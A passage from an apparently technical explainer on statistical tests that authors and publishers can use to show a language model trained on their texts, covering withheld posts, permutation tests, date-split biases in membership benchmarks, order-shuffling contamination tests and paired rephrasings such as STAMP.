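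Clustering explains the results with many passages per post better than the result with five. In a similar example with 200 posts per side, five passages per post in each part and ten independent scores, a correlation of 0.1 would produce a p-value of 0.002 or less only about 8% of the time, while a correlation of 0.3 would do so more than half the time. Nobody has published the correlation for this blogger. Other flaws in the procedure may have contributed, such as the treatment of extreme values, which also produced false positives in some variants that Maini and colleagues tried. One could easily test the clustering explanation by dividing the unseen posts at random a few hundred times and counting the false positives, first with passages as the unit and then with whole posts.

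### Testing whole documents

The remedy is to analyze whole posts, since the author drew posts at random, not passages. The tester assigns each post to A or B, fits the regression on A, and averages its output over the passages of each post in B, so that each post contributes one number. The test statistic is the difference between the mean for published posts and the mean for withheld posts.

To find out how unusual the gap is, the tester reassigns the labels "published" and "withheld" at random among the posts in B, keeping the number of each the same, and computes the gap again. If $b$ of $R$ such reshuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

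$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+R}.$$

This is called a permutation test. It needs no assumption about correlation within a post, because all of a post's passages are relabeled together. It also remains valid if some posts resemble each other, because the p-value depends only on the author's random draw. The tester can also reshuffle the labels of all the posts and repeat the entire procedure each time, including the splits and the regression. Averaging the gap over many splits then gives one statistic with one valid p-value, so the tester no longer needs the rule for combining ten p-values. This adds little computation because the target model has to score each passage only once.

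Simulations support both this test and a simpler alternative. In *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020), ordinary t-tests that ignored clusters gave too many false positives. A permutation test that accounted for clusters had a false positive rate of at most 6.4% at a nominal 5%, within the simulation's margin of error. The simpler alternative is a t-test on one average per cluster, and its rate stayed close to 5% in every case Nugent and Kleinman tried, from 10 clusters to 100. More elaborate corrections need more clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, cites a minimum of about 50 for the usual adjusted standard errors.

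Some recent studies of membership keep documents whole when dividing their data. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) put no document in both the training and test data for its membership classifier, then checked the sets with four kinds of text-only classifier. A claimant who withheld posts at random can use such a check to find a faulty draw or a difference in file format, provided that the text-only classifier is also trained and tested on different posts.

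### The cost in power

A test on whole documents will miss real training more often than the original test appears to. In the example with 40 posts per side, the 1,000 passages on each side carry as much information as about 294 independent ones. If training shifts the scores by 0.1 standard deviations, a correct test at the 5% level detects it about 33% of the time, compared with 72% for 1,000 independent passages per side. Taking more passages from the same posts helps little, because even an unlimited number would carry only as much information as 400 independent ones. Adding posts helps much more. With 136 posts per side and 25 passages from each, the claimant would have the equivalent of 1,000 independent passages per side.

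Pooling documents helps a claimant much more with some kinds of text than with others. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) measured how well membership scores distinguish members from non-members at four scales. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the AUC on scientific papers was 50% for sentences, 56% for paragraphs, 70% for documents and 94% for collections of documents. On court opinions, it rose only from 51% for sentences to 55% for collections. A blogger cannot know in advance which of these cases their posts will resemble.

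Two methods can recover some of the lost power. The author can write posts in pairs on similar subjects and toss a coin to decide which post in each pair to publish. The tester then swaps labels only within pairs, which removes much of the imbalance in topics. With ten pairs, the lowest possible p-value is $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.001. The tester can also subtract a control model's loss from the target's, so that posts on difficult subjects no longer stand out. A poorly matched control only weakens the test, because the random draw makes its errors as likely to favour the withheld posts as the published ones. With drafts, a poor match could make the result invalid.

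The random draw does not remove the publication effect, because readers quote only the published posts and the blogger may return to them later. An author can reduce this effect by treating a series of connected posts as one unit in the draw and by not summarising earlier posts in later ones.

### How much to withhold

A withheld post has no readers and earns nothing, so an author will want to withhold as few as possible. If the author has $N$ posts and withholds a share $q$ of them, the information in the comparison is proportional to $Nq(1-q)$. Withholding half the posts gives the most information, but withholding a fifth still gives 64% as much, and withholding a tenth gives 36%.

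If a blogger with 1,400 posts withheld 140 of them, comparing those with the 1,260 published posts would be as informative as comparing two groups of 252. With 25 passages per post, a correlation of 0.1 between passages from the same post, and half of the posts set aside for fitting the regression, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.12 standard deviations. That corresponds to an AUC of about 53% for a single passage. For an author with few documents, the number of possible draws also limits the p-value. Withholding one post out of 20 allows only 20 draws, so the p-value can't be below 0.05. Withholding two allows 190 draws, which lowers the minimum to about 0.005.

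The method suits people who regularly produce many separate pieces, such as bloggers, columnists, and publishers of recipes or reference entries. It suits newspapers less well, because news that is held back loses its value within days. A novelist can't withhold random chapters from a novel. The method also doesn't work for writing that is already published.

### Proving that the draw was honest

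A court would have only the claimant's word that the withheld posts were chosen at random. A dishonest blogger could write careless posts after the dispute began and present them as the withheld ones.

A precedent comes from disputes over stolen models, where the owner of one model claims that someone copied it to make another. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, found that most methods for settling these disputes guard against a dishonest suspect but neglect a dishonest accuser. An accuser could depart from the agreed procedure undetected and win a claim against a model that was not stolen. Their attack used specially constructed inputs that would not work in the same way here, but dataset inference has a similar weakness because the accuser supplies the evidence.

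A cryptographic hash can provide much of the missing proof. It is a short code computed from a file, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. Before publishing any of the posts, the author can compute a hash of all the finished posts together with the seed, the number a program uses to generate the random draw, and publish the hash somewhere that records a reliable date. If there is a dispute later, the author reveals the seed and the files, and anyone can check that neither has changed and that the seed selects the posts that were withheld.

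This proves that the author fixed the draw beforehand, but not that it was random. An author could try 1,000 seeds, use a public model to measure how predictable the two sets are under each, and publish the hash for the draw that most favors the published posts. That draw would typically look like a one-in-a-thousand event, and the published posts would probably be easier for another model to predict too. To prevent this, the seed should come from a source the author can't control, such as a national lottery held after the hash is published. The author would have to announce the lottery date, and the rule for turning the result into a selection, at the same time as the hash.

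With such a seed, an author gains nothing by including careless posts, because they can't know whether the draw will publish or withhold them. Publishing a separate hash for every post also helps, because the list of hashes shows how many posts there were and which ones the draw selected. A claimant who says that some withheld posts have been lost then can't hide which ones are missing, and a court could treat those posts in the way least favourable to the claimant.

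The hashes do not prove that the withheld posts stayed private. But a claimant has little reason to lie about this, because the test is less likely to detect training if the developer also trained on the withheld posts. The hashes also do not show where the developer got the published posts. If other websites copied the blog, the test could correctly detect training that used those copies.

### Held-out text can be used up

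Running the test requires submitting the withheld posts to the target model, so the provider receives them if the model runs only on its computers. Zhao and colleagues point out that a developer could use disclosed held-out text for later training. The posts would remain valid evidence about any model the provider finished before the disclosure, but the gap could shrink or vanish in later models. *Dataset Inference* (2021), which introduced the method for classifiers, advised owners to settle a claim with as few queries as possible because each query reveals part of their private data.

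This problem does not arise for models with downloadable weights, which the author can test on their own computer without showing the posts to anyone. For other models, a third party could run the test on a copy of the model that the provider can't monitor, if a court orders it. Otherwise, the author has to ration the withheld posts. The blogger with 140 withheld posts could divide them at random into four batches of 35 and reveal only one batch in each dispute. The separate hashes can still be used to verify the remaining batches later. Comparing one batch with the 1,260 published posts gives as much information as comparing 68 withheld posts with 68 published ones.

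## Dividing a corpus after publication

An author who kept no drafts and withheld nothing could still try to divide the published work into a suspect set and a held-out set. The simplest way is to do this at random, so a blogger with 1,000 posts online might draw 500 of them to serve as held-out text. The two halves are exchangeable, but the draw comes too late to keep any post out of the training data. A developer probably has either both halves or neither, depending on whether it scraped the blog. The halves get similar scores either way, so the p-value doesn't indicate whether the developer trained on the blog. Even if the scraper missed 40% of the posts, about 40% would be missing from each half.

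Random selection helps only if it determined which text entered the training data, as it did for the Pile. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) point to a larger example, DataComp-LM. Its developers collected 240 trillion tokens of web text and trained models on smaller pools drawn from it at random. Pages outside a small pool are good held-out text to compare with pages inside it, as long as the tester applies the same filter to them that the developers applied to the pool. The pools are public, so an author can search them instead of using a test, but the models are still useful for measuring how often a test goes wrong.

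A tester can also spoil a random division by filtering the held-out texts afterwards. Wikipedia articles in the Pile's held-out data share on average 32.5% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, which makes members and non-members harder to tell apart. One group of researchers therefore removed held-out texts that shared more than 20%. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) checked the result with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text and ignores their order. Its AUC was 50% for research papers and 51% for computer code before the removal, and 73% and 86% afterwards, probably because the remaining texts were unusual. An author who drops held-out posts because they resemble published ones would create the same kind of difference between the two sets.

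### Texts from after the cutoff

Dividing a corpus by date seems to provide held-out text, which a draw made after publication cannot. A text written after the developer finished training the model can't have been in the training data. A columnist could therefore compare columns from before the training cutoff with columns from after the model's release, without having set any aside beforehand.

Columns from different years also differ in other ways, which can distort the test. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, liken this design to an observational study rather than a randomised trial. They imagine a system whose output doesn't depend on its training data, and an auditor who compares books from before 2020 with books from after 2023. A classifier can separate the two groups by vocabulary and topic, so the auditor may wrongly conclude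 that the system has revealed its training data.

Maini and colleagues showed that this happens with real models. They started with WikiMIA, a benchmark that compares older Wikipedia articles with articles from 2023 or later. Min-K% Prob had an AUC close to 70% on it, so it seemed to detect training data. They then replaced the older articles with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation set. Neither the replacement text nor the newer articles were in the training data, so a score that measured training should have had an AUC of 50%, but the AUC was still 70%.

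That is a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. With 1,000 passages per side, the expected $t$ is about 17, so a claimant who ran the test on these two sets would get a highly significant result against a developer who had trained on neither set.

Das and colleagues wrote a program that extracts the dates from each WikiMIA text and labels the text as old if none is from 2023 or later. The program identified 52.3% of the older texts while mislabelling 5% of the newer ones. The best published method that consulted a language model identified 43.2% at the same error rate, and a bag-of-words classifier identified 94.7%.

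BookMIA, a similar benchmark made from books, has the same problem. It compares excerpts from books that GPT-3 had memorised with excerpts from books first published in 2023 or later. A bag-of-words classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 91.4%. Some of this came from recognising particular books and authors, since the AUC fell to 80.3% when no author appeared in both the classifier's training and test data. The rest came from overall differences between the two groups, some of which are only formatting. Meeus and colleagues found that contractions differ between the groups, with "didn't" in one and "did not" in the other.

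### The Project Gutenberg books

A more careful design keeps the period of writing the same and varies only when a text went online. Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, makes this possible. In 2019, researchers copied its books into a dataset that later became part of the training data for several models, including OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. Volunteers have added more books since. In earlier work, Meeus and others compared the books in the dataset with those added later, using only books first published between 1850 and 1910 so that the language in both groups should be equally old.

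The bag-of-words classifier nevertheless separated the earlier additions from the later ones almost perfectly. Meeus and colleagues give its AUC as 97% in one place and 99.7% in another. The most useful words came from the notices that Project Gutenberg puts at the beginning and end of each file, whose wording had changed over the years. After the researchers cut the first and last 10% of every book, the AUC was still 89%. The later additions had less old-fashioned formatting and fewer racial slurs.

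Das and colleagues found an even smaller clue in the notice at the top of a book, which contains a link to the book's web version. The link ends in ".htm" in older files and ".html" in files added after a certain date. By searching the first 1,000 characters for such clues, they identified 55.1% of the books in the training data while mislabelling 1% of the others. The best method that used the model had identified 18.8%. When they ignored the notices and searched the text of the books, they still identified 16.6%.

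Such clues can also affect a model's scores. A model trained on thousands of files with the old notice will predict that notice accurately. If someone added the notice to the top of a book the model had never trained on, the opening of that book would also get a low loss. The claimant can fix this particular problem by removing the notices, but has to know about them first. A new template or copyright line on an author's own website could have the same effect.

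### Texts from just before and just after the cutoff

If the time between the two sets is the problem, the obvious fix is to shorten it. Economists use a method called regression discontinuity to study rules with a sharp threshold, such as an income limit for welfare payments. They compare people just below the limit with people just above it, who should be alike in most other respects. Meeus and colleagues applied this idea to OpenLLaMA, whose training data ends in February 2023. They used arXiv papers posted that month as members and papers posted in March as non-members.

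This removed most of the shift. The bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 53.4% (standard deviation 2.7 points), compared with 69% for an earlier set of papers with a wider range of dates. The membership scores were also close to chance, although the February papers were in the training data. The researchers tested single passages and single papers, so their result doesn't show whether a test on the whole month would have detected the training.

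Even papers published a month apart can differ in wording. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", a model released that month, or a file name connected with a conference deadline. If the membership scores differed by as much as the words did, with an AUC of 53.4%, the gap between the two sides would be 0.12 standard deviations. A test with 1,000 passages per side would then have an expected $t$ of 2.7 and a p-value of about 0.003.

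A claimant can measure this drift by making the same comparison at an earlier date. If the developer trained on the columns from both November and December, or on neither, a gap between those two months can't come from training. The claimant can repeat this for several pairs of months and check whether the gap at the cutoff is larger than the others. The comparison needs many texts per month, and a weekly columnist publishes only four or five. By contrast, arXiv adds more than 10,000 papers a month, and a newspaper may publish thousands of articles.

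Zhang and colleagues accept that a narrow window can reduce the shift, but give three reasons why it still makes a poor proof. The first is that the comparison covers only text published just before the cutoff, so showing that a developer trained on a publisher's articles from last February would not show that it also trained on the publisher's archive.

They also doubt that anyone outside the company knows the real cutoff. A developer may update a model without changing the official date, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some material from after the stated cutoff. Some of the supposed non-members may then be in the training data, which can cause the test to miss real training. This error favours the developer, who also announces the date.

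Zhang and colleagues' third objection is that the test has little power. The cutoff is the date of the newest data, and a company may have collected a given source much earlier. They imagine that OpenAI copied the *New York Times* website in 2022 for a model with a cutoff in April 2023. Articles from March 2023 would not be in the training data, so the test would correctly find no sign of training on them, even though the company had trained on decades of older articles. Recent text has also had less time to spread to other sites, which makes training on it harder to detect.

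A narrow window is more useful to a claimant who gets a positive result than to a developer who wants a negative result to clear them. Even with a positive result, the claimant must show that the window is narrow enough.

### Selecting texts that look alike

Another repair keeps the wide range of dates but selects texts from the two sets that resemble each other. Eichler, Champeil and colleagues (2024) tried this on the Project Gutenberg books in *Nob-MIAs*. They removed the notices from 7,300 books in the 2019 dataset and 2,400 later additions, all first published between 1850 and 1910. A text-only classifier still distinguished random samples from the two groups with an AUC of 84%.

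The researchers first matched the groups on one property that earlier researchers had blamed for the shift, the share of a book's short character sequences that also appear in the rest of the training books. The distributions of this share became almost identical, but the classifier's AUC fell only to 82% because the matching left nearly all the other differences between the groups.

Their second method trains the classifier on one sample of old and new additions, applies it to the remaining books, and keeps those for which its estimate is closest to 50%. A newly trained classifier had an AUC of only 58% on the selected books. The strongest membership test they tried combines 52 scores with a linear regression, much as dataset inference does. On OpenLLaMA, its AUC fell from 74% on the random samples to 63% on the selected books, so part of its earlier success had come from the shift. On a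 Pythia model, it fell only from 69% to 67%.

The remaining success could come from training, since both models had trained on the older group, or from differences that the classifier missed. A text-only AUC of 58% is well above the 52.8% that is enough for a false positive with 1,000 passages per side. The method also keeps at most a quarter of the books in each group, and those books are the least typical. Eichler and colleagues designed it to measure the accuracy of membership tests on books already known to be in the training data. A claimant could use it to choose passages, but the result would apply only to those passages.

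A statistical alternative is to keep all the texts and give them different weights. Let $\pi(x)$ be the propensity score, the probability that a text with the features $x$ belongs to the suspect set and not to the held-out set. If the sets are the same size, the tester can give each held-out text the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}.$$

A held-out column with $\pi = 0.2$, which looks typical of the later period, counts as a quarter of a text, while one with $\pi = 0.8$, which could easily have come from the earlier period, counts as four. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) tested such weights on simulated data. A shift between the groups made a membership test look better than it was, but with the weights, its performance matched that in simulations without a shift.

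Reweighting requires the old and new texts to overlap. Cebere and colleagues find that their corrections, which also use propensity scores, keep their statistical power only when the overlap is sufficient. If a classifier separates the two sets with an AUC of 97%, a few untypical held-out texts will carry most of the weight.

The method also assumes that, among texts with the same features, scores for text outside the training data follow the same distribution in both groups. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) states this assumption for a related correction. It is especially doubtful for texts from different dates. Suppose a columnist writes about an election before the cutoff and then, in nearly the same words, about another election after it. The training data contains thousands of other articles about the earlier election and none about the later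 one. The model will predict the earlier column more easily even if the developer never copied it, and comparing the two columns' style or vocabulary would not reveal why.

### The best matching so far

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) achieved much closer matching. The researchers built matched sets for nine kinds of text using the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. For each kind, they found texts from the same source that the developer had not used, and discarded any that shared 20% or more of their 13-word sequences with the training data. A search program then picked texts from the training data until the two sets had the same number of texts, nearly the same length and very similar word frequencies. Where the information existed, the program also matched dates, and the researchers took texts from just above and just below the developer's quality threshold.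 The bag-of-words classifier's AUC was between 48% and 52% for every kind of text.

On these sets, the best single score was the zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest, with an average AUC of 68%. Much of this came from collections of mathematics problems, where the more effective methods averaged 86%, compared with 59% on everything else. On research papers, which are closer to what most authors write, they averaged 50%.

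In a second version, the researchers chose the training texts at random, without matching. The AUC of individual methods rose or fell by up to 42 percentage points. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 29 points for the plain loss and fell by 31 for the zlib ratio. Someone using only the zlib ratio would have missed the training, and someone using only the loss would have greatly overestimated the evidence for it. Dataset inference can use a difference in either direction, so both changes would add to the apparent evidence.

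Even sets matched this well are not equivalent to a random draw. Banaei and colleagues object that such benchmarks, including this one, lack a control model trained without the texts in question, so nobody can tell how much of the 68% comes from training. The sets are also small. The web page sets have 150 texts per side, so the text-only AUC has a standard error of at least 3 points.

A claimant would find the method hard to copy. Shi and colleagues could match the two sets of texts on date because the developer had left out texts from the same period, and they could search the training data to confirm it. An author who divides their work by date can't do this. The author also has only a few hundred texts to choose from, while the researchers had millions.

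### A publisher's case: 34 O'Reilly books

A study of O'Reilly Media's books, by Rosenblat and colleagues, shows how a publisher might divide its books by date to test a commercial model. O'Reilly publishes technical manuals, and its founder, Tim O'Reilly, is one of the study's three authors. The researchers divided the 34 books into 13,962 paragraphs of about 110 words.

The researchers had only the public interface to OpenAI's models, so they couldn't use the loss and relied on the quiz mentioned earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from another company, wrote three paraphrases of each paragraph, and the OpenAI model had to pick out the original. The researchers repeated each question with the versions in all 24 possible orders, so that a preference for the first or last answer would cancel out. A book's guess rate is the proportion of correct answers, averaged over the book. Random guessing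 would give 25%.

The held-out text consisted of books published after the model's training cutoff. The researchers left out books from the year of the cutoff, as well as new editions that differed little from older ones. They computed how well the guess rate distinguished the older books from the newer ones, separately for free and paywalled text. The free text was the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and the whole of chapters one and four.

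| Model | Books before / after cutoff | Guess rate on later books | AUC, paywalled text (95% interval) | AUC, free text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 / 5 | 78% | 82% (60–96%) | 64% (36–93%) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 19 / 5 | 57% | 56% (28–83%) | 55% (20–84%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 / 19 | 31% | 54% (28–77%) | 64% (39–86%) |

Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly books, though they call the finding preliminary. All 34 books were in LibGen, a large pirate library, so OpenAI could have obtained them there.

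GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time even in books it could not have trained on, because it is good at distinguishing human writing from another model's paraphrase. A high guess rate alone therefore does not show that a model was trained on a book. Comparing older and newer books accounts for this skill, which should help equally with both unless the books themselves differ.

There are only 19 older books and five newer ones, and the two groups may well differ in more than age. The AUC of 82% means the older book had the higher guess rate in about 78 of the 95 pairs of one older and one newer book. If the 24 books were exchangeable, a rank test would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. However, all five newer books are from 2024 and cover subjects such as accessible websites and energy-efficient software, while the older group includes two guides to the programming language C#.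 Originals may simply be easier to spot in some subjects than in others.

The researchers use GPT-4o Mini to check for a shift over time. It has the same training cutoff as GPT-4o, so if older books were easier for any model, GPT-4o Mini's AUC should also be high. The check rules out a shift that affects both models equally, but a larger model is likely to be more sensitive to subtle differences in style. It will also have learned more from tutorials, forum posts and documentation about the same software as the older books. The interval for GPT-4o Mini is wide enough to include 82%. Pooling individual paragraphs of paywalled text gives much narrower intervals, 63% to 66% for GPT-4o and 48% to 51% for GPT-4o Mini, but this calculation ignores clustering.

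The free text could have been a stronger check, because it comes from the same books and has the same dates. If the passage of time explained the result, the free text should also have a high AUC. Its AUC was 64%, but each book's score averages only about 80 free paragraphs, compared with about 370 paywalled ones, and noisier averages separate the books less well. For single paragraphs, the difference was only 60% against 64%. The free text is also more formulaic. Its most common three-word phrase is "in this chapter", and the researchers suggest that a model may remember such text less well. If so, the free text may also be less sensitive to a shift over time, which would make it a poor control for one.

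None of the controls rules out the publication effect or shows how the text reached OpenAI. The researchers mention that users may have pasted excerpts into their questions to the model. The study is therefore reasonable grounds for demanding the company's records, but weak evidence on its own.

O'Reilly could run a stronger test without withholding any text, because it has a large catalogue and new models keep appearing with later cutoffs. Books from 2022 are held-out text for GPT-3.5 Turbo but may be in the training data of GPT-4o. The publisher could test the same books on a series of models and check whether the guess rate for each year's books rises, relative to the others, when the cutoff passes that year. A fixed difference between the books could not produce this pattern, but the publication effect could.

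### Testing the order instead of the text

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that does not require a search for similar text. It checks whether a model was trained on the questions used to evaluate it. The order of questions in a test file is usually arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. A model that was trained on the file may do so because it has learned which question follows which.

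The tester joins all the items in their published order and computes the model's log-probability for the whole sequence, then does the same for many shuffled versions. The formula for the p-value is the same as in the permutation test for withheld posts. Here $R$ is the number of shuffled versions, and $b$ is the number of them whose log-probability is at least as high as the published order's.

The shuffled versions serve as the held-out text. They contain the same words as the original, so they can't differ from it in topic, date or polish. The tester can also produce as many of them as needed.

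With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/101. To get stronger evidence with less computation, Oren and colleagues divide the file into consecutive groups of items, or shards. For each shard $i$ they subtract the average log-probability of its shuffled versions from that of its published order,

$$s_i = \log P(S_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{\pi}\, \log P(S_{i,\pi}),$$

and use a t-test to check whether the average of these differences is above zero. This version relies on the usual approximation behind a t-test and on the items being independent, while the simple version needs only a random order.

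To test the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and inserted ten sets of test questions between 1 and 100 times each. Most sets had about 1,000 questions, which the researchers had shuffled beforehand so that their order was arbitrary. The p-values were close to zero for every set that appeared at least ten times, and about $2 \times 10^{-11}$ for one set with ten copies. The method detected some sets with only two copies, but it was unreliable with so few. The researchers then tested four public models and found little evidence of widespread training on test questions.

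*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of language models across many languages, later applied the same test to models with about 7 billion parameters, with very different results. The test flagged every model except one at a significance level of 0.001. Developers may have trained on these datasets, but the result also depends on whether the published order was arbitrary. One of the flagged datasets, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If the questions about one passage are grouped together in the file, any competent model will assign a higher probability to that order than to a shuffled one, whatever its training data.

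Most authors' work fails this condition because its order isn't arbitrary. The chapters of a novel have to come in order, and a blog post may refer to the one before. Alphabetical entries also fail, since a model can predict that "basil" comes after "anise" without having trained on the book. If an editor arranged poems or essays for effect, a model might be able to predict that order too.

The test could work for a collection of short, self-contained items, such as recipes, quiz questions, aphorisms or brief reviews, if the author shuffles them before publication and can prove it, for instance by publishing a hash, as with withheld posts. The author doesn't have to withhold any items, and even ten have more than 3.6 million possible orders. The publication effect is also small, because a reviewer may quote a recipe but will rarely reproduce the sequence. An online shop might reproduce it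 by printing the table of contents, so the tester should leave out the titles.

The items also have to appear together in the training data. If each one has its own web page, the developer will probably mix those pages with millions of others before training, and the model won't learn their order. A single long page or an e-book is better. The items should also be short, because the evidence comes from how well the model predicts each item from those before it, and a file of long essays contains few transitions between items. The experiment suggests that the collection needs to occur several times in the training data, which is more likely for a popular book of quiz questions than for a little-known one.

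## Rephrased versions kept private

An author can also create held-out text without withholding any article from readers. They finish two versions of each article, toss a coin to decide which one to publish, and keep the other private. The two versions have the same author, subject and date, so comparing them avoids most of the differences that make it unreliable to compare articles split by date.

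Suppose the author does this for 20 articles, and a model later gives the published version the lower loss in 16 of them. If the developer trained on none of the articles, and their publication did not affect the model in some other way, each article had an even chance of coming out like this. The probability of 16 or more is

$$\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=16}^{20}\binom{20}{k} = \frac{6196}{1048576} \approx 0.006.$$

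The two versions of an article can differ in quality. One may be more polished and therefore easier to predict, but the coin toss made it equally likely to be published or kept private. The articles can also be related to one another. Even if all 20 were about the same subject, that would not distort the result, because the author tossed the coin separately for each.

In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) used this idea to build a test that works with any membership score. The test may need more text than an author has. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) objects that the test assumes the owner can mark 1% to 10% of the training data.

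Preparing more than two versions gives more information per document. *RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this to computer code. A programmer prepares $m$ versions of each file that differ only in the name of a variable, and publishes one at random. The tester ranks the versions by the model's loss. As with withheld posts, the random choice makes the published version equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $m$ if the developer did not train the model on the file.

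The tester then adds up the ranks across all the files. With five files and two versions of each, the p-value can't be below 1/32, or about 0.03. With ten versions of each, it can be as low as 1/100,000. When Qu and colleagues limited false positives to 5%, their test identified more than 90% of the code collections they had used for training, compared with about 54% for the best earlier method.

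### How STAMP works

In STAMP, the method of Rastogi and colleagues, a language model rephrases each document several times, since few writers would do this by hand for everything they write. The author publishes one version and keeps the others private. Each version carries its own watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice.

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. To add the watermark, a program feeds the preceding tokens and a secret key into a hash function, which divides the vocabulary into a green list $G$ and a red list. The program then raises the logit $l_k$ of every green token $k$ by a constant $\delta$:

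$$\hat{l}_k = \begin{cases} l_k + \delta & \text{if } k \in G,\\ l_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the green tokens would have had half the total probability at some point in a sentence, setting $\delta = 2$, as Rastogi and colleagues did in one experiment, raises their share to 88%. A different key produces different lists, so one version may have "long-lasting" where another has "enduring".

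Companies normally use such watermarks to recognise text their models wrote, but STAMP doesn't need to detect the pattern. It uses the keys to make the versions differ in arbitrary ways. The watermark also pushes the text towards less predictable words, which models tend to memorise better.

To run the test, the tester computes the perplexity (PPL) of the published version $q'_i$ of each document and of its $m$ private versions $q''_{i,j}$, and takes the difference

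$$d_i = \mathrm{PPL}(q'_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{PPL}(q''_{i,j}).$$

A negative difference means the model predicts the published version better than the average private one. To test whether the mean difference is below zero, the tester limits the most extreme 5% of values and then runs a one-sided paired t-test. The test statistic is $t = \bar d\,/\,(s_d/\sqrt{n})$, where $\bar d$ and $s_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ differences.

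The formula averages several private versions because any single one may have unusually low perplexity by chance. If perplexity varies between versions of the same document with variance $\sigma^2$, the difference $d_i$ has variance $\sigma^2(1+1/m)$, which is $2\sigma^2$ with one private version, $1.2\sigma^2$ with five, and never less than $\sigma^2$. Using five versions instead of one therefore raises the expected $t$ by 29%, and using more than five can add at most another 10%. Rastogi and colleagues also found almost no improvement beyond five.

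### The experiment with four benchmarks

Rastogi and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to rephrase 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks used to compare models: TriviaQA (general knowledge), ARC-C (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). They scattered the public versions through a collection of web pages and trained Pythia 1B further on the resulting 6.7 billion tokens. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data.

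They compared STAMP with dataset inference and with PaCoST, an earlier test that also uses rephrased questions. The table gives the p-values. The model had been trained on the tested text in every case, so low values are correct.

| Test | TriviaQA | ARC-C | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaCoST | 0.0016 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Dataset inference, private versions as held-out text | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
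| Dataset inference, other questions as held-out text | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| STAMP without pairing | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| STAMP without watermarks | 0.02 | 0.0051 | 0.02 | 0.0014 |
| STAMP | 0.00012 | 0.00028 | 0.0007 | 0.0000066 |

Pairing made the largest difference. Without it, STAMP detected the training on only one benchmark at the 5% level. Watermarks lowered the p-values by factors of 18 (ARC-C) to about 210 (GSM8K), but the test also worked on all four benchmarks without them. An author who dislikes watermarks, or can't add them to a commercial model's output, can still use paired rephrasings.

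Training left only a tiny trace in any single question. When the researchers used perplexity to tell public from private versions one at a time, the AUC was 48% to 50%, no better than chance. The test needed about 600 questions to give p-values of around 0.001 consistently. It could also detect training on part of a benchmark, if the training data included at least 40% of the questions.

Longer documents provide more evidence. In a second experiment, the researchers rephrased the abstracts of 500 papers from a 2024 conference and 44 posts from the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*. They trained Pythia 1B further on both, mixed with about 3.3 billion tokens of web text. For the newsletter, they rephrased and compared individual paragraphs, although the model trained on whole posts. STAMP gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ for the abstracts and 0.0024 for the newsletter. Without pairing, the values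 were 0.01 and 0.07. Dataset inference gave 0.05 for the abstracts, with other abstracts as held-out text, and did not detect training on the newsletter.

These results give a rough idea of how many documents an author would need. If the differences are approximately normal, the p-value for the abstracts implies that the model gave the published version the lower perplexity in about 62% of cases. The probability of getting at least 16 out of 20 would then be about 7%. About 65 abstracts would give the paired test an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% level. For the much shorter TriviaQA questions, it would take about 460.

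The researchers trained on a few billion tokens in the benchmark experiment, whereas a commercial developer trains on trillions. The evidence weakened as they added more web text, though only slightly between 4 and 6 billion tokens. They expect larger models to memorise more, which would strengthen the evidence, but they did not test this by training one from scratch.

### Why the original can't be the comparison text

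Publishing the original and having a model rephrase it later, when a dispute arises, would be simpler and would also work for writing that is already online. *PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) does this for benchmarks. A small model, Llama 2 7B, rephrases each question. The target model answers both versions, and the tester then asks it whether each answer is correct, using the probability it assigns to "Yes" as its confidence. A paired t-test checks whether this confidence is higher for the original questions.

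The method worked in a controlled experiment. After the researchers fine-tuned two models on 1,000 questions, the p-values for those questions were $6 \times 10^{-8}$ and 0.0002. For questions outside the training data, they were 0.92 and 0.75. The researchers then tested ten public models on six benchmarks. Of the 60 p-values, 24 were below 0.05, compared with about three expected by chance. Nine of the ten models had at least two such results.

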